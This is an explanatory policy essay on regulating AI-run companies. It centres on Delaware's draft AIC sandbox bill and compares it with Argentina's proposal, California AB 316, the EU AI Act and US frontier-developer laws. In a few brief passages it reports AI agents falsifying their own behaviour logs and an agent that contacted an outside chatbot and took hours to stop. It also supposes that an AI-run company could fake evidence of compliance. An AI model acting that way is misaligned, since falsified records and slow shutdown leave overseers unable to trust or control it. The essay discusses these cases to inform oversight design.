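Some duties in British financial regulation and European data protection law require a firm to achieve a result, not just to take reasonable steps towards it. Reed and colleagues argue that these duties are much less strict in practice. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed it will only have to put things right for the future. Regulators also expect firms to manage risks through systems that can reduce failures but never eliminate them, so they find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. The duty becomes something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute.

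Reed and colleagues base this on the regulators' guidance and policies rather than a count of penalties, so it isn't clear how often it happens. Microsoft funded the research but would gain little from their suggestion that regulators extend some duties to AI suppliers.

Reducing penalties for companies that follow the guidance weakens deterrence just as a lack of assets does. A company that could afford a $20 million fine might pay only $1 million for repairs because it followed the guidance. If the regulator catches one in ten such breaches, the expected penalty is $100,000 per breach. An AI-run company could also produce convincing evidence that it had followed the guidance even if it had not.

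The law could keep the strict duty for compensation and consider diligence only when deciding on punishment. The distributor would then have to pay every customer it made ill, however good its paperwork. The owner would be personally punished only for failing to do something that someone in that position could have done, such as testing the recall system or giving the microbiologist the power to stop a truck.

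## What do the first laws and bills for AI-run companies require?

The most detailed attempt to write duties for companies like the food distributor is a draft bill in Delaware. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 have their legal home in the state, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The 36-page draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), is dated June 2 and would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company, and a single "member", in effect its owner, would fund it. AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt participants from some of its rules.

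The draft combines all the main styles of regulation.

| Duty | Style |
|---|---|
| Convince a committee that the applicant understands its business and can test, monitor and end the trial | Management-based |
| Tell each business it deals with who is behind the AIC, that the state doesn't endorse it, when the trial ends and where to complain | Prescriptive |
| Hold a minimum amount of capital, and enough for the business | Performance-based |
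| Make a signed record of each action by the managing agent, and keep all records for two years after the trial | Prescriptive |
| Promptly report "adverse events" | Management-based, as part of monitoring the plan |
| Be able to shut down the agent | Performance-based |
| Finish the trial within 24 months | Prescriptive |
| Answer for what the agent is presumed to have known and intended | General duty or liability |

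In return, an applicant can ask for exemptions from particular Delaware laws. The agency that enforces a law can veto an exemption from it, so the food distributor would be exempt from a state temperature limit only if food officials agreed. Criminal and consumer protection laws always apply. Two members of the state's AI committee told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that they couldn't foresee which rules applicants would want to avoid. When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear plant, the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said he didn't think a company would do that in the real world.

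### "An adequate understanding of the innovation"

The draft defines an innovation as a novel use of an AI agent to conduct business. The committee must decide whether an application shows "an adequate understanding of the innovation" and a sufficient plan to test, monitor, assess and terminate it, but the draft doesn't define "adequate".

The committee could judge whether applicants have an adequate understanding by testing whether they can predict what the company will do when something goes wrong. This would be more useful than asking what the agents are for, which every applicant would know, or how they reach their decisions, which no applicant would know because even the developers of AI models can't fully explain it. The committee could give the distributor's owner 20 situations, such as a recall at 2 a.m. or a failed refrigerator, and have them write down what the agents will do without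 asking the agents. It could then simulate each situation. An owner who got 18 right would understand the company fairly well, even without knowing any microbiology, but one who got 8 right would not.

Under the draft, the test of understanding is instead the application, which the agents could write. The draft also doesn't require any particular person to have that understanding. The applicant must be an organization, and the human point of contact it must name doesn't need to know how the company works. An applicant could therefore pass without meeting the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

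The committee would also have to work quickly. The Secretary of State's office would have 10 business days to check an application, consult other agencies and make a recommendation. The committee would normally have to decide within 30 days of the filing, though it could extend this by another 30 days, or by up to 60 if the applicant agreed. By comparison, Canada's energy regulator took nearly a year to audit one pipeline operator's management system. Only two of the committee's ten voting members would need experience with AI. The others would include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, or their representatives.

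Even a good understanding could soon be out of date. The company's operating agreement must summarize the "structure, abilities, and training" of its agent, but the member can change all three as long as the summary stays correct. A summary such as "a large language model that manages a food business" would stay correct however often the distributor replaced its model. The state could suspend an AIC for departing from its approved application, but if the application were vague, few changes would count as departures.

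The admission test also protects too few people. An AIC in the sandbox could deal only with other organizations, which would suit the distributor because it sells to shops and restaurants. The committee must make sure that the plan protects those businesses if the trial fails. An applicant has to describe the risks to everyone else, but the test doesn't cover those risks. A diner who ate bad salmon would have had no protection under this test and no notice that an AI-run company had supplied it.

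### Who would pay?

The member would not normally be liable for the AIC's debts. They would be liable if they used the company for fraud or to willfully violate the law, or if they let it do business that they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. They would also lose part of their protection if the company had too little capital.

The AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount that the Secretary of State would set. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. The draft doesn't specify the minimum or require it to reflect how much harm the company could do.

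The AIC can't make payments to its owner that would leave it short of capital. This partly solves the problem of a company giving away its profits before the regulator arrives. Suppose the minimum capital is $1 million. If the distributor has $4 million in assets and owes $1 million, it could pay out just under $2 million. If it also faced $3 million in claims over a bad batch of salmon, it could pay out nothing. But the agents keep the accounts, and if they hadn't recorded those claims, the owner might receive the $2 million and keep it, because an owner has to repay an improper payment only if they knew it was improper.

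Another clause could make the owner pay far more. The owner must keep adding money so that the company always has enough capital, and the company's creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose a court orders an AIC with $1 million in assets and no other debts to pay its victims $10 million. To cover that debt and meet the same $1 million minimum, the company would need more than $11 million, so the owner would have to add over $10 million. Limited liability is supposed to protect owners from having to do this. A court might read the clause more narrowly, since the draft also states that the company's debts are its own. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the legal scholar Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would protect its owners from liability.

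Because the sandbox accepts only organizations as members, the distributor's owner would have to set up an ordinary company to be the member. This could limit the owner's losses, since the duty to add money would be worth no more than that company's assets. The applicant must prove that it has enough capital when it applies, but the draft has no clear rule that money must stay in it afterwards. Victims could recover everything or almost nothing, depending on how courts read these clauses and how rich the member is.

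The draft permits but doesn't require insurance, and it is unclear who would sell it. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as arguably an entirely new challenge for insurers that cover directors' and officers' liability.

### Records, reports and the off-switch

The duty to sign decision records applies only to the one agent that the member designates as manager. If it applied to every decision at the distributor, a 24-month trial would produce 146 million signed records. The distributor's other 399 agents come under a broader rule to keep records made in the ordinary course of business, which covers everything an agent receives or produces.

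The bigger weakness is that the draft lets the agents keep the log of their own behavior. They could falsify it, as some agents did in OpenAI's July incident. The log would be much better evidence if the draft required a separate system to record every command.

The draft leaves the committee to define "adverse event" later. A definition that covers only confirmed illnesses could delay the first report of a listeria outbreak until more than two months after the delivery, while one that covers warm deliveries might give the distributor something to report every day.

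An applicant must swear that it can terminate its agent, but the draft doesn't set a time limit or require a drill. OpenAI has far more staff and expertise than the distributor, yet it took more than two and a half hours to stop the agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September.

Stopping the agents would also leave the business running, with trucks on the road and cold stores that someone would have to watch. If an AIC has no managing agent, its member must designate a new one within 30 days and run the company in the meantime. If the state dissolves the company, the member must settle its affairs. Either way, the distributor's owner would suddenly be responsible for work that had involved 200,000 decisions a day.

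The application must include a plan for ending the trial early that covers how the company would meet its existing obligations. The committee could improve this part of the bill considerably by requiring a plan that people can carry out without the agents, for example by having another food company on call to take over deliveries. Otherwise the state might hesitate to use its off-switch, because restaurants would lose their supplies.

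### What the agent is presumed to know

A court would presume that an AIC knows any fact that its agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

This would ease Hoel and Aguirre's worry about proving what a company's agents intended. It would also give a company less reason to avoid learning about its own risks. The distributor couldn't easily claim not to know that listeria grows in refrigerators, because a model trained on medical texts can infer it.

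However, a capable model can work out nearly anything in a textbook, so the distributor might be presumed to know about dangers that a human-run competitor may never have heard of. A presumption can usually be disproved, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. The distributor might have to show that its model would not have inferred the danger, which could require testing that only the model's developer can do.

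The presumptions apply to the agent and the company but not to the member, so a court would still need separate evidence that the member knew, or should have known, about a willful violation. The draft would make it easier to hold the company responsible but not much easier to hold a person responsible, so victims would depend heavily on the capital rules.

### The argument over the bill

John Nay, the chief executive of the compliance software company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, are the bill's main public advocates. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that banning AI-run companies is unlikely to work. They say these companies will move offshore and operate anonymously if the United States doesn't offer them legal status. They argue that regulators could see an AIC, and people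 it harmed would have someone to sue.

The draft provides much of what courts would need. Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that the law can't work on AI agents without ways to identify who is responsible, trace causes and establish who had authority, and sometimes a guarantee that money will be available to pay. The draft addresses these needs with a registration number, a log, a rule that the managing agent acts on the company's behalf, and a capital requirement. Each has weaknesses, but an anonymous group of agents would lack all four provisions.

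The comparison with an ordinary company is less favorable, because a limited liability company can already use AI agents and its victims can already sue it. It is less certain that an agent could set one up or run it alone. Nay argued in 2023 that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an agent from running a company. But according to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez told Delaware's AI commission that an agent probably couldn't start a limited liability company because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. A careless owner could still name a human manager on paper, let the agents run everything, and avoid the log, the disclosures and the presumptions.

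The sandbox would therefore probably attract companies that are more careful than the ones regulators should worry about most. Good results in the sandbox could then make AI-run companies in general look safer than they are. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive to join, which gives the state a reason to keep the shield generous.

Critics have concentrated on that shield. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor to ask for documents about the plan, including safety assessments and records of the industry's involvement. Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state action on AI, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He also worries that AI companies could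 use state programs like this one to shape regulation against their competitors, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026). Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, also considered the shield too generous and its justification underdeveloped.

That worry has some basis. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) notes that the case for the plan comes from the official who would run it and the founder of a company helping to build it. The Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its other voting members, recommend whether to accept each application and set the minimum capital. The Secretary has also promoted the AIC as a source of revenue for Delaware, which gets about a third of its budget from company taxes and fees. The proposed tax of $1,000 a year would bring in little at first, since even 20,000 AICs would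 add only about 1 percent to that income. But a state that hopes to attract a new kind of company has a reason not to deter the first ones. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain took responsibility for offshore safety away from the department that also promoted oil production.

Outsiders would have trouble checking how the committee used its power. Applications and reports would be exempt from Delaware's public records law, and committee members would have to keep them confidential. The public would see mainly what the committee chose to publish, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the trial as a way to test AI-run commerce "in daylight". Nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit or reject a company.

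The committee would have to issue a final report within six months of the last trial. But the act would expire 36 months after its enactment, and the sandbox could run until about then. Unless the legislature extended the act, it could expire before the report was due.

A resolution asked the state's AI commission to write the bill by January 2026, according to Delaware News, but the draft came five months late. As of November 19, nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly, Quinn reports. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need a three-fifths majority in both houses because it includes a new tax.

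### Argentina's human representative

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a more radical kind of company in the *Financial Times*, a "non-human corporation" run entirely by AI agents or robots. It would need no human shareholder, owner or director. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* compares the proposal with existing arrangements in Wyoming and the Marshall Islands, which recognize organizations run largely by software but still assume some human involvement.

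Argentina's bill provides for a human representative and a promoter, the usual legal term for whoever sets up a company. These are prescriptive requirements, because an official can check whether someone holds each role. But a promoter's work normally ends once the company exists, whereas Delaware's member would have a continuing duty to fund the AIC.

It helps a court to have a human representative to contact, but that person may not control what the company does. The distributor could hire a lawyer in Buenos Aires to receive its mail, and that lawyer might learn about an outbreak only from the lawsuit.

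### California removes an excuse

California's AB 316 bars defendants in civil cases from blaming the AI alone. It applies to any company that develops, modifies or uses AI, and it does not create a new kind of legal entity.

The law is purely a liability rule. It doesn't tell the food distributor how to prevent listeria or require a plan for doing so. It also leaves other defenses in place, so the distributor could still argue that its salmon didn't cause the illness, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that a supplier was to blame. A victim may therefore have to prove much the same things as before, and in an AI-run company most of the evidence will be in the agents' records.

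Delaware's presumptions would go further than California's law by helping the victim prove what the company knew. But California's law applies to every company, including one that would never volunteer for a sandbox. The two could also be combined, since the presumptions would be most useful against a company that can't blame its software.

### Duties for AI users in Europe

The EU AI Act regulates AI according to how people use it. Its bans on some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, are prescriptive. For "high-risk" uses, including hiring and credit scoring, it relies mainly on management-based rules. The provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, test the result and keep doing this for as long as the system is in use.

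The Act also puts duties on "deployers", the organizations that use such systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

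If the food distributor operated in Europe, these rules would cover an agent that assigned deliveries according to each driver's past behavior, because managing workers is on the list of high-risk uses. Oddly, they would not cover an agent that decided how long to keep chicken, because running a food warehouse isn't listed. Food safety law would still apply to the chicken, but it doesn't require anyone to oversee the agent.

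The distributor could also take on new duties without its owner noticing. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. If the managing agent told the routing agent to start ranking drivers by punctuality, the company might need a full risk-management system because of a change that took a second and never appeared in the owner's daily summary. A human-run company could make the same mistake, but somebody would probably have to buy or build the new system first.

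The requirement for competent human overseers is the Act's clearest obstacle to a company run entirely by AI. The distributor would have to hire someone who understood both employment decisions and the agents that made them. This could help drivers if the overseer had enough time to review each case. It wouldn't make anyone responsible for the company as a whole, because the Act requires oversight of particular systems.

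### State laws for AI developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to the companies that build the most capable models. Of the laws in this section, they are the clearest examples of management-based regulation because developers write their own safety plans.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The deadlines are prescriptive, but the law lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

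The RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), New York has opened registration for these developers before the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. That is little for a company with at least $500 million in revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

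Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. Audits make it harder for a developer to ignore its own plan, but how much they achieve will depend on whether auditors judge the plan's quality or only whether the developer followed it.

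None of these state laws would apply to the food distributor, which rents its models. They also focus on catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one of a few specified ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Repeated errors in reading use-by dates would not normally count, so the developer could follow its framework and pass every audit while hundreds of distributors using the model shipped chicken past its use-by date.

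The developer laws could still make the distributor somewhat safer, since a model that is less likely to deceive its developer may also be less likely to deceive a warehouse owner. But nobody has to tell the developer how 400 copies of its model divide up the work in a food company, and the developer's plan doesn't cover the dangers that arise from how they divide it.

| Law or bill | Status | Main styles | Would it apply to the food distributor? |
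|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's AIC bill | Draft, not yet introduced | Management-based admission, with prescriptive and performance-based conditions, backed by liability | Only if it joined the sandbox |
| Argentina's bill | Proposed | Prescriptive, in its required roles | Only if it became a non-human corporation there |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Liability | Yes, if a victim sued under California law |
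| EU AI Act | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Mostly management-based, with prescriptive bans | Partly, for example when its agents manage drivers in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Management-based, with prescriptive reporting deadlines | No, only to large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Management-based, with prescriptive reporting deadlines | No, only to large developers |
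| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Management-based, with compulsory independent audits | No, only to large developers |
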